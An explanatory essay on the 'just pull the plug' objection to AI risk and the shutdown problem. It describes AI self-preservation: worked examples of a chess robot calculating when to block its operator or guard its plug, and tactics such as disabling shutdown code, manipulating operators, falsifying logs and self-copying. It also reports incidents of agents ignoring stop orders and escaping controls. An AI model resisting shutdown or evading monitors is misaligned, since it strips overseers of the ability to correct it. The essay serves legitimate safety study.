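# "Just pull the plug": the unplugging objection to AI risk and the formal shutdown problem

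## The objection and what it assumes

The unplugging objection is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence is no grave danger because people could switch it off if it misbehaved. *The kill switch* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, recalls a colleague who used to say that computers would never be dangerous because anyone could pull the plug out if they got cheeky. *The Off Switch*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, describes Sarah, a fictional sceptical AI researcher who sees no existential risk (of human extinction or permanent ruin) because "we can just turn off systems if they become a problem". *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that British Foreign Office officials asked its writer whether we can just unplug AI if it gets too dangerous. Donald Trump made a version of the objection in September 2026, when he said that people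 "always have something to stop them", a remark Axios quoted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Futurists were debating the objection on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. The best-known reply is that a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal without power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave this argument its standard form in 2008. Researchers then began to treat shutdown as a design problem. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford proposed utility indifference, a way of offsetting what a machine would lose by being shut down, so that its expected utility is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful machine that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes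 the order. In 2016 and 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the off-switch game, in which a machine unsure what a person wants chooses between acting, switching itself off and letting the person decide.

### Four premises

As an argument, the objection has four premises.

1. Means: people can cut the power to the system.
2. Notice: they find out that it is misbehaving while cutting the power would still prevent the harm.
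3. Will: the people who control the power choose to cut it.
4. Non-resistance: the machine does not stop them.

These assumptions imply that a misbehaving system will be shut off before it does anything terrible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues arrived at nearly the same list from an engineering perspective. An agent may be hard to shut down, people may struggle to tell whether shutdown is necessary, switching the agent off may be expensive, and the agent may act to prevent shutdown.

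All four premises have to hold at once for every system dangerous enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 90 percent chance of holding in some emergency, independently of the others. The chance of all four holding would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is poor odds for a last line of defence. If a premise fails, people can no longer rely on the plug for reassurance, but a catastrophe does not necessarily follow. A program that nobody can switch off may be harmless, or people may have some other remedy.

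The objection looks obvious for an ordinary computer, and for good reason. Suppose a faulty script on a desktop computer starts deleting the owner's photographs. The script runs entirely on that machine, which has one power cable within the owner's reach. The owner can see the folders emptying on the screen, and can lose at most what is on the disk. Cutting the power loses only an unsaved document, and the owner needs nobody else's agreement to do it. The script won't resist, because it contains only instructions for deleting files.

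Much the same can be true of a modern AI agent. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent begin deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she did the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Fortune counted the episode as evidence that rogue AI has arrived. All four premises also held, though notice only barely: Yue was watching, she had a way to stop the agent, she wanted to, and the agent ignored her instructions but did not prevent her from shutting it down.

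The premise that people have the means to shut a system down weakens once the system no longer sits in one place under one operator. The RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer told Peter Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a cutoff for a local incident is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." He called a global cutoff almost impossible. Strong AI systems run across many computers, and engineers design important services without a single point of failure so that they keep running when some machines lose power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, add that data centres have their own backup power. A program that copies itself is even harder to stop. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot imagined AI spreading a computer worm, a kind of malware that replicates. Defenders would have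 to go "device by device by device" and interrupt every copy simultaneously.

People may fail to notice a danger in time because a system moves too fast or because it conceals what it is doing. *Un-unpluggability* treats the two problems as linked, since the earlier people see a danger coming, the less quickly they need to react. People may also know exactly how powerful a system is and still mistake what it is doing with that power. Axios reported on Anthropic's own tests of the automated monitoring for its model Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The company says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that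 is right, people lacked warning in a real incident because the monitoring was inadequate, which is a fixable problem.

People's willingness to shut a system down depends largely on what else would stop working. Conscious Entities answered the colleague who wanted to pull the plug with the example of a computer running air traffic control. Once it is off, somebody has to land the planes with pencil and paper. The blog's remedy was to keep simpler substitutes ready and make sure that people can disconnect vital equipment from the central machine and work it by hand. Without such preparation, shutdown becomes more disruptive as institutions come to depend on a system, and the people affected have every reason to object. *Un-unpluggability* asks, "Who is the 'we' that intends to unplug the system?" *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies are reluctant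 to turn off their revenue streams, and that when they saw models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident. The site is making a case for alarm, but Vermeer, who thinks a local cutoff is easy to build, likewise told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one".

People may lack the means or the will to shut a machine down, or fail to notice the need, even if the machine does nothing, but the assumption that it won't resist fails only if it acts. Soares and colleagues list disabling the shutdown code, physically keeping people from the button, manipulating the programmers into not pressing it, and building new agents that have no button as ways it could resist. Business Today reported in *A kill switch won't save us from rogue AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural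 networks, expects a superintelligent machine to be able to talk the people in charge of the switch out of using it.

Resistance of this sort also undermines the assumption of independence in the calculation above. A system could falsify logs so that people don't notice a problem, persuade them not to shut it down, and copy itself onto other people's computers so that they lack the means to do so. Colgan and colleagues make this point about the safeguards that come before a power cut. An adversarial system would try to make all of them fail at once, so such a failure would not be bad luck. Much therefore depends on whether a machine would have any reason to resist, and researchers borrowed terms from decision theory to address that question.

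### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent, here, is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. A chess program, for example, has the goal of a good result. Its programmers can write that goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. A win might be worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. These numbers don't imply that the program has feelings. Only the relative gaps between them matter, so multiplying them all by ten would not change any of the program's moves.

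Now suppose the program is considering two moves. It can trade queens and steer for a quiet ending, which it estimates will lead to a win 30 percent of the time, a draw 60 percent and a loss 10 percent. Or it can keep its queen and attack, with a 50 percent chance of winning, 10 percent of drawing and 40 percent of losing. The expected utility of a move is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

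- Trade queens: 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.60
- Attack: 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.55

The program trades queens. If its programmers had valued a draw at only 0.2, the figures would be 0.42 and 0.52, and the program would attack on the same estimates. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest such figure. Soares and colleagues study this kind of agent, and most of the later theorems are about it. It is an idealisation. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that philosophers dispute whether artificial agents fit it, and that one that does may have a set of conflicting goals.

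This utility function doesn't mention queens, but in most positions the program will guard its queen because a side with a queen wins more often. Keeping the queen is an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued as a means to another goal. The program drops it as soon as keeping the queen no longer helps it win, as it does here. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal too, because the program can't win games without power.

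An ordinary chess program doesn't resist being unplugged because it can choose only legal moves and represents only the pieces on the board. This is why it is safe to assume that familiar software won't resist. The assumption could fail if a program had the same goal but more options and a broader picture of the world. Soares and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Simple agents are easy to program to stop at the press of a button, and trouble starts only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider doing something about the button.

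### A working switch and a reason to leave it alone

A company could fit a cutoff to every rack in its data centre and confirm with monthly tests that it works, without learning whether the software in the racks would have reason to disable the cutoff, given the chance. Conversely, a program might place exactly the same value on running and on stopping, and so have no reason to touch any switch, while copies of it run on ten thousand computers that nobody can find.

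The unplugging objection is mostly about whether people have a working switch, while the formal shutdown problem is about the machine's reasons for allowing or resisting its use. *Un-unpluggability* recounts a conversation in which the Foreign Office officials asked whether they could just unplug a dangerous AI. Its author first thought of the technical literature on off switches, but discussed the mechanics instead because motives and incentives "are really a separate question". Soares and colleagues, who study those incentives, say plainly that they do not expect anyone to use their techniques to attach literal buttons to real agents. They chose the button because it is a small case of corrigibility, which means that a system tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off.

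They focus on incentives rather than a stronger switch because they distrust any design in which the machine would resist shutdown if it could. They compare this to a toaster that is going to burn the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. A machine smarter than its makers might get around limits that looked solid to them, so they want one that never has an incentive to resist. The machine must also remain useful, since one that switched itself off immediately would solve the problem trivially. And it must not seek its own shutdown, because a machine that valued shutdown too highly could have reason to behave badly until somebody pressed the button.

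If somebody proves that agents of a certain design have no incentive to interfere with their off switch, the non-resistance premise is well supported for those agents. But switching off one that runs air traffic control would be as disruptive as before, and one that does harm too slowly or obscurely for anyone to see would go on doing it. The proof does help a little with the other premises, since an agent with nothing to lose by shutdown has one less reason to hide its conduct or plead with its operators. It doesn't help operators find a missing copy, though, or make a company more willing to halt its best-selling product.

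A proof that most agents of some kind have an incentive to resist shutdown also has limits, because it does not show that they can resist. A sceptic may accept the proof and still hold that a machine could not stop people from unplugging it. That dispute is about the machine's capabilities, which the theorem does not address.

Thorstad also argues that a result about incentives can answer the objection only with further premises about what the agent's goals are and how much weight it gives each one. The objection is meant to rule out catastrophe, so the relevant case is one where the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe and people have asked it to stop. An agent might carry on with a task despite a routine shutdown notice and still give way in that extreme case, for instance because the catastrophe would wreck other things it values.

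## Who said "just pull the plug", and what they meant

The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned cutting the power to thinking machines in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on BBC radio's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He was explaining why people disliked the idea of a thinking machine, not reassuring them. One reason was that it might think better than they do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Turing left open whether cutting the power would work. He thought the danger was remote, but expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

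In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that "some people", whom he did not name, had suggested being ready to cut the power to an ultraintelligent machine, one far cleverer than any human, to stop it from taking over. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments on LessWrong, quotes his answer. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. In this scenario the machine never has to disable the switch, because it chooses the people who control it. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the motivation of machines, as they do with politicians.

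Cosma Shalizi, later a statistician, used the plug to classify technologies. In *Potentially Runaway Technologies* (1994), a page of his online Notebooks, he called pulling the plug "the crudest form of human control", and added "if necessary by nuking the machines". He asked whether any technology could escape even that, and whether any could leave people with no other control. His candidates included artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and nuclear power. Shalizi gave no answers, but his second question exposes a weakness in the objection, because people who can stop a technology only by destroying it can no longer correct or redirect it.

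Several later examples come from Extropians, a mailing list for futurists that started in 1991. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and a reader of lukeprog's timeline noted that the public archive begins in 1996. The archive therefore doesn't show how common the objection was in the list's first years. The surviving messages and later interviews and blog posts show why some people found the objection convincing. Some thought that nobody would program a machine to resist, or that a computer has no body to resist with. Others expected people to see trouble coming, or to isolate the machine and limit its resources.

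### Nobody would build a machine that resists

On 24 November 1999, Extropians subscriber Rob Harris answered a proposal to give every AI hard-wired laws, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and to confine it to a "sandbox", a closed-off part of a computer. Harris (1999) thought this had engineering backwards, because programmers tell a system what to do rather than starting with an all-purpose machine and holding it back. Living things came to seek resources, he argued, because the genetic material that copied itself fastest outnumbered the rest. He could not see what resources would mean to a program, or how such competition would begin inside a computer unless a programmer specified by hand which programs got to reproduce. He accepted that somebody could still evolve a program that tried to survive, but said it would succeed only "Until I pull the plug."

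Harris was defending the non-resistance premise. He mainly argued that the machine would have no motive to resist, and treated unplugging as a fallback for the occasional program that did. His argument works only if a motive to survive has to come from evolution or from a programmer who puts it there. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, agreed the same day that builders have to specify what a system should do, but disputed Harris's dismissal of "seed AI". Harris had taken the term to mean artificial life, while Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. An argument that evolution would not get started in a computer does not address a machine that programmers write and that then improves itself.

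Ben Goertzel, who was developing AI agents called Webminds, gave a similar reason in October 2000 on SL4, another futurist mailing list. His message survives in the Extropians archive because Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, forwarded it there. Goertzel was not very worried about AI becoming evil through its own motives. He wrote that Internet AI systems would not grow up among predators and prey, and that their success would depend on being useful to people. He worried more about people using AI for evil.

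Goertzel did not mention unplugging, though he accepted something close to the non-resistance premise. But an extract he attached from his forthcoming book gives a reason to doubt the means premise. In it, he considered setting up a global authority to ensure that only compassionate Webminds got onto the internet, and rejected the idea because nobody owns the internet. An authority that can't control which programs go online would also struggle to remove them afterwards.

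In 2010 Goertzel took up the question of motives again on a discussion list run by the Lifeboat Foundation, which is concerned with threats of human extinction. *Risks from computers like Terminator II* (2010), a blog post by another participant, records the exchange. Goertzel hoped to make an AI stable by design, using an architecture called GOLEM and a partly formal argument that it would stay stable as its intelligence grew. The odds seemed better still if its designers kept it from growing much more intelligent, though such designs needed a lot of computing power. The blogger replied that a fixed, benevolent goal might not be enough. Robots committed to human survival could decide that human freedom endangered it, and a machine told to make people happy would need a way to measure happiness, such as watching for smiles through a webcam. In the blogger's account, neither of them suggested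 pulling the plug as a fallback.

The AI researcher William Uther raised the objection unprompted in an email interview with Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor. Kruel asked researchers about risks from AI in 2011 and 2012, but none of the questions in his *Interview series on risks from AI* concerns switching a machine off. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Uther told him that most researchers were building tools and working on "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation". He did not believe that anyone would build a system like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that sets out to destroy humanity. He added that "It isn't hard to build in an 'off' switch", and that in most cases this would be a very simple solution to Skynet-like problems.

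Uther's claim is narrower than the slogan. He said "in most cases", and he was talking about machines that set out to kill people. He expected real trouble to look more like the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods, and the apprentice can't stop it. He found this less worrying because such an AI would not be trying to hurt anyone. A LessWrong commenter agreed with the comparison but thought Uther had missed how badly such a case could go. They disagreed about whether a machine has to be hostile before it becomes hard to stop.

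Some people treated a working off switch as a matter of competent engineering. In a 2016 discussion of kill switches on Conscious Entities, a commenter named John Davey wrote that a program nobody can turn off is usually bad programming, and that people should blame the programmer. That standard is fair for software, but programmers may not meet it with a machine that learns its behaviour from data. The computer scientist Ernest Davis of New York University discussed the design problem with a research group in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He disagreed with Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, three prominent writers on the dangers of advanced AI, about, among other things, how hard it is to design a system that people can turn off. According to Long's *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* (2019), Davis doubted that the risks from superintelligence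 were substantial and tractable enough to merit dedicated work.

### A computer has no arms or legs

Another defence of the non-resistance premise is that the machine physically couldn't resist, whatever its motives. A program in a data centre can't push a technician's hand away from the power cable.

The best-known phrasing, "Just turn the computer off, bro", comes from an opponent of the objection. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an April 2023 post on LessWrong, used it to sum up remarks by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economics blogger Noah Smith. According to the post, their gist was that today's AI systems are merely computer programs and that computers aren't dangerous in everyday life. The post added that people new to the debate dwell on computers' lack of arms and legs.

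The slogan is the post author's wording, not a quotation from any of the three. The post also describes Aaronson as demanding a specific scenario for how AI would kill everyone, which is a request for evidence and doesn't assume that people could unplug the AI. One commenter thought Aaronson had asked only about the next models after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system at the time. Someone could doubt that those models would end the world without believing that people could unplug any machine anyone ever builds.

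The post answers the argument with a scenario. A hostile AI starts as "a big bunch of matrices on some supercomputer" and becomes an adviser to the company that hosts it. It keeps supplying profitable advances, secretly takes over the systems of rival companies, and persuades one of them to let it build robots. A few years later, the great powers depend on those robots for their economies and armies. The AI never needs a body of its own because people build the equipment and connect it.

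The title refers to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while showing the technicians false readings. Stuxnet shows that software can break machinery without a body and hide what it is doing. But people wrote it and chose its target, so it is weaker evidence that a program could plan and carry out a takeover on its own.

A commenter on the post gave a better version of the sceptical argument. The commenter argued that every step that kills people in the scenario needs robot factories, drones or laboratories ("dangerous end-effectors"), so the AI can't reach the last step if people keep control of them. The commenter accepted that someone could argue that an AI would be persuasive enough to get control of them, but denied that this follows automatically from the existence of a very intelligent program. On this view, people don't have to unplug the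 AI if they can disconnect the equipment it would use. But they do have to keep control of that equipment, and the post describes companies and armies that lose to their rivals if they refuse to automate.

### People would see it coming

David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, defended the premises of notice and will when he told Kruel that he expected people to be so concerned about the misuse of intelligent computers that they would take safeguards. In the same interview, in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he said he was surprised that people weren't already more concerned, so his prediction depended on concern growing as the machines improved. He also wanted designers to build some kind of ethical system into robots, but warned that designers would have to understand the robots well enough to be sure the robots could not get around it.

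Uther thought that if somebody started a system like Skynet, everyone else would destroy it quite quickly. He also said that machines smarter than people would speed up progress in AI, but not massively in the short term, because AI is hard. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, likewise told Kruel that AI systems could become more and more capable but would not be completely uncontrollable or incomprehensible. If Uther and Wang were right, people would have time to watch a dangerous system develop and would understand roughly what they were seeing.

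Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, was an optimist who thought AI could improve very quickly. He gave a machine that could do about 80 percent of human jobs a 50 percent chance of making itself vastly superhuman within days, and a 90 percent chance of doing so within five years. Yet he put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI at 0.01 percent for the century. Some LessWrong readers found it hard to reconcile such a low risk with such rapid improvement. One suggested that machines built to do particular jobs would have no reason to take over. If this was Nilsson's reasoning, his confidence depended on the machines' goals rather than on how much warning people would have.

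Even with plenty of warning, the person who controls the power has to act. Uther and Plaisted imagined a frightened public or the rest of the world turning on an obviously hostile machine, but they did not consider operators who depend on a machine that looks only faulty. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, saw no danger from clever AI, but he told Kruel that people would become cyborgs who rely completely on built-in technology, and that many already could not live their modern lives without their gadgets.

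### Who was talking to whom

Kruel's interviews show that some of the people who dismissed the danger were experts. He approached researchers with established reputations, and Uther knew the mathematical theories of ideal AI that worried LessWrong's readers. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel questioned 37 experts, and most of those who replied found human extinction from human-level AI implausible. This doesn't show how many of them supported the unplugging objection, because a researcher could find extinction implausible for other reasons, such as expecting human-level AI to be centuries away or machines to have no ambitions.

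Opponents recorded several of the bluntest versions, and they tend to repeat an argument in its simplest form. Good was refuting a suggestion he attributed to "some people", Conscious Entities quoted a colleague and called the idea an over-simplification, and the 2023 slogan was a critic's summary. Harris and Uther spoke for themselves, and each gave a reason why the machine would not fight back.

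People who took the danger seriously also asked about an off switch. In November 2000 Spike Jones, a friendly reader of the Extropians list, noted that speakers on nanotechnology always described possible safety measures. Jones asked whether the Singularity Institute, which wanted to build a self-improving AI safely, had anything that would let it "hit the off switch if something goes awry". Brian Atkins, the institute's director, replied in *Re: Humor* (Atkins, 2000) that the institute thought about safety every day, but that an off switch was not currently in the plans, though one might become more possible later. The institute mainly intended to reduce all possible risks before it hit the "on switch", by controlling the starting conditions and running simulations.

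Jones saw an off switch as an ordinary precaution, and asking for one did not imply that the machine would otherwise be harmless. Atkins wanted the safety work finished before anyone started the machine. That makes sense if nobody can count on stopping it afterwards, but it leaves little room for error if the simulations miss something. A switch that might fail is still worth having, as long as nobody relaxes the other precautions because of it.

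### Isolation and limits on resources

James Rogers made the most careful case for human control on the Extropians list in October 2000. He argued that an AI would have to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else, and that he had seen no convincing argument against controlling its growth. He did not assume that it would be friendly or that people would notice in time if it wasn't. If people lacked adequate emergency measures when somebody built the first AI, he thought they should put hard limits on its resources until they had them. He thought a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful and would attract enough money to begin moving people off the Earth. He wanted to be watching from a very safe distance before anyone released an unconstrained one.

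This defence of the means premise starts before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a laboratory runs an AI on one rack of computers with no network connection, behind a fuse that limits the current. The fuse works the same way however clever the software is, and the laboratory knows where the whole system is. Such limits would also help people notice trouble, because a machine with less computing power can do less before anyone reacts. But they don't limit intelligence perfectly, since better software can get more out of the same hardware.

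Rogers also gave up the unplugging objection's claim that AI poses no grave danger, since he wanted to leave the planet before anyone released an AI. He held that people could control the danger if they prepared in advance. Most of the sceptics quoted above would have found his precautions excessive, but his argument still holds if they are wrong about the machine's motives.

Dan Fabulich replied to Rogers the same month in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (Fabulich, 2000). He argued that an AI much smarter than people could convince them to release it, setting aside stories in which the machine hacks its way out with "an external LED and a ballpoint pen". The AI would keep begging for a little access, perhaps just a web browser, and he could not imagine a liberal democracy refusing for ever, especially once a wider public heard its arguments. If people cut off all communication, he thought,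 they would have turned the AI into "a giant space heater" and might as well terminate it.

This is a strong objection to permanent confinement, but Rogers had proposed limits only until people had other protections. The machine would have to persuade people to lift them before then, and its keepers would know that it had a reason to try. Fabulich also draws too stark a choice between a persuasive machine and a useless one. An AI that produced only mathematical proofs, which a simple program checked, could be valuable without addressing the public. But people would be giving up most of what they want from a general-purpose machine, and each success would increase the pressure to let it do more.

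Rogers's plan also required everyone capable of building such an AI to accept the limits. Eugene Leitl, another Extropians subscriber, wanted people to pause this kind of research. Atkins replied on 2 October 2000 that the world had no "Turing Police" to enforce a pause and that he saw none developing. A month later, Atkins told Jones that the Singularity Institute had found a competing AI project with a nonzero chance of "waking up", due for completion around 2003. That forecast was wrong, but a laboratory worried that a rival would finish first would have had a reason to lift the limits early.

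## Why a machine with no survival instinct might avoid being switched off

According to the self-preservation reply, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The agent therefore doesn't need a separate motive to survive, which Harris thought evolution or a programmer would have to give it. Omohundro made the case with a robot that plays chess.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) opened his paper by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answered that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off. The example came from a remark by Ron Arkin, according to *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of Omohundro's presentation in Memphis on 3 March 2008. Arkin had ended his own talk, on the ethics of military robots, by suggesting that some listeners might have preferred to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told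 them that chess machines could be harmful too. If one misbehaved, "you might think you can just unplug it", but the machine would try to prevent this.

He starts with a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which people unplug it scores very low. Any action that makes unplugging less likely therefore raises the number of games the robot can expect to win. If the action itself sacrifices few games, it scores higher than doing nothing, so the robot takes it. The robot doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence to protect its power supply, since it needs power to win games.

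Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In a talk that November, he warned against building very powerful systems on the assumption that people could turn them off if they didn't like the results.

Omohundro (2013) later wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* that when nervous onlookers ask roboticists about safety, a common answer is "We can always unplug it!", though he didn't name any roboticist who had said so. He replied that a chess robot that expected the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it would have reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder. It would also have reason to spread copies of itself across different places, so that losing one mattered less.

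Omohundro's robot needs no feelings to avoid being switched off. When a journal printed the passage about it, the publisher joked in a notice carried by PsyPost (2014) that a computer beaten at chess "could be a very sore loser", which misleadingly implies that the machine has feelings.

### When resisting is worth the cost

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but defending its plug would take the time it needs to win 50 of them. An operator is walking towards the socket. The robot estimates a 90 percent chance of being unplugged if it does nothing and a 20 percent chance if it blocks the way.

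- Do nothing: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 expected wins
- Block the way: 0.8 × 950 = 760 expected wins

The robot blocks the way. Now suppose nobody wants to unplug it, but a cleaner has a 2 percent chance of doing so by mistake. Guarding the socket would halve that risk, but the robot would again have to give up 50 games.

- Do nothing: 0.98 × 1,000 = 980 expected wins
- Guard the socket: 0.99 × 950 = 940.5 expected wins

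This time the robot ignores the plug and keeps playing chess. In general, suppose the robot expects V wins if it stays on and gives up c of them by resisting, and the chance of shutdown is p if it does nothing and q if it resists. It resists when (1 − q)(V − c) is greater than (1 − p)V.

The result depends on V. If the robot expects 100,000 more wins instead of 1,000, guarding the socket against the cleaner gives 98,950.5 expected wins and doing nothing gives 98,000, so it is now worth guarding against a small risk that the first robot was right to ignore. Omohundro's robot counts every game it will ever win, so its V could be enormous.

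People can also deter resistance by punishing it. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro observed that even psychopaths behave properly in a society that reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain. Suppose the operators only want to switch the robot off overnight, which would make it miss 10 of its 1,000 games, and they scrap any robot they catch resisting. With a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the robot can expect 950 wins if it resists and 990 if it complies, so it complies. With only a 0.5 percent chance, it can expect 995 wins if it resists, so it resists.

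The threat of punishment also stops working if the operators already plan to scrap the robot, because it then has nothing more to lose. Punishment is therefore more useful for routine maintenance than for the emergencies that the unplugging objection is about. Omohundro doubted that ordinary humans would be powerful enough to carry out the punishment, and thought they would need other AIs to do it for them.

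### From chess to almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are those that help it achieve that final goal. The thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation first, followed by keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

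Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that an agent's final goal extends into the future. An agent that still exists later can often help advance such a goal, so it has a reason to survive. He claimed only that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that don't value survival for its own sake would still care about it "instrumentally to some degree". This is more cautious than Omohundro's prediction that the robot will try to stop anyone who reaches for the plug.

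He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge, like hunger. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people with all sorts of aims do it because failing to would get in the way of those aims.

This argument assumes that the machine's goal depends on the future. A robot whose only goal is to win this afternoon's game loses nothing if people unplug it tonight. But Bostrom warned that goals that look limited may not be. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking its count indefinitely, since each check makes it slightly more certain and it has no other goal. Bostrom used the example to explain why such an agent might seek unlimited resources, but the agent could also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't keep checking without power.

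Another complication, which Bostrom noted, is that software can copy itself. A program might not care whether people switch off one computer, as long as a copy with the same goals is running on another. In that case it would not resist being unplugged, but it would be no easier to stop. Omohundro thought that even systems with copies would usually try to preserve themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of the other copies' commitment.

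Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its most quoted form. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he described a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. He wrote that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, and that its wish to go on existing would be neither innate nor put there by humans. He added that people who propose to "switch them off" talk "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". In his slides, Russell (2017) shortened the argument to "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and put it alongside Turing's 1951 remark about turning off the power at strategic moments.

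In later slides Russell set it out as a syllogism. The robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch. The conclusion also requires that somebody is likely enough to press the switch before the coffee arrives, and that the robot would lose less by disabling the switch than it would gain. On a five-minute errand in a quiet office, the robot would do better to go straight to the coffee machine. An Alignment Forum entry on the phrase adds that nobody must have taken other measures to prevent the behaviour, and that the robot must understand that it can't fetch the coffee while switched off.

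Bostrom's "wide range" of goals is also vague, and mathematicians later tried to establish how many goals favour staying on.

### What sceptics said about the premises

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, restated the argument as advice: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once you've been turned off, you should try to stop anyone from turning you off. His nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, but audience members at his talks had stood up, red in the face, and screamed objections. Some accused him of anthropomorphising, and others said the argument applied only to evolved systems or only to emotional ones.

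Those objections fail because the argument relies on neither evolution nor emotion. Omohundro allowed exceptions for what he called "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but he considered them irrelevant to most real systems. Elsewhere, he proposed a machine that switches itself off after a year.

Another complaint he reported, that "economics doesn't describe intelligence", deserves a better answer, because he took his model of a rational agent from economics. His defence in 2007 was that irrational agents waste resources. A system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste petrol driving in circles. He expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove such faults and end up maximising expected utility. Bostrom was less sure that agents must remove all their inconsistencies, since an agent that doesn't expect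 to meet anyone who would exploit them loses little by keeping them. But the chess robot doesn't have to be perfectly rational to avoid being switched off, as long as it usually chooses actions that it expects to help it win and understands what the plug does.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program would never try to avoid being switched off, because its goal has meaning only within its search space, the game of chess. The paper concedes that a system with a wider search space is different. If people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it says, they shouldn't be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. This concession covers Omohundro's case, since he was talking about machines that can act in the world.

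Giving a chess-playing robot more goals doesn't by itself solve the problem, though many people's first reaction is that nobody would build a robot that cared only about chess. In his Memphis talk, Omohundro mentioned a robot that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide how to weigh them. Unplugging that robot ends both games, so it has more reason to resist than one that only plays chess. Extra goals help only if they sometimes favour letting people switch the robot off, as the goal of doing what people ask does.

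Bostrom answered that a single-minded AI, such as one that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand. It is less clearly true of systems that learn from huge quantities of human writing, because they may pick up many human concerns from it. Researchers have since run shutdown experiments on such systems.

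Mark Waser, an AI researcher, thought that intelligence itself would solve the problem. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2008), he held that ethical behaviour is an "attractor" for goal-driven systems, meaning a pattern they tend to settle into. He blamed human wrongdoing on a lack of foresight and intelligence. He also proposed defining intelligence to include the desire to live and work together in a community, which he said would remove the existential risk. But redefining intelligence does not stop anyone from building a capable machine that lacks this desire.

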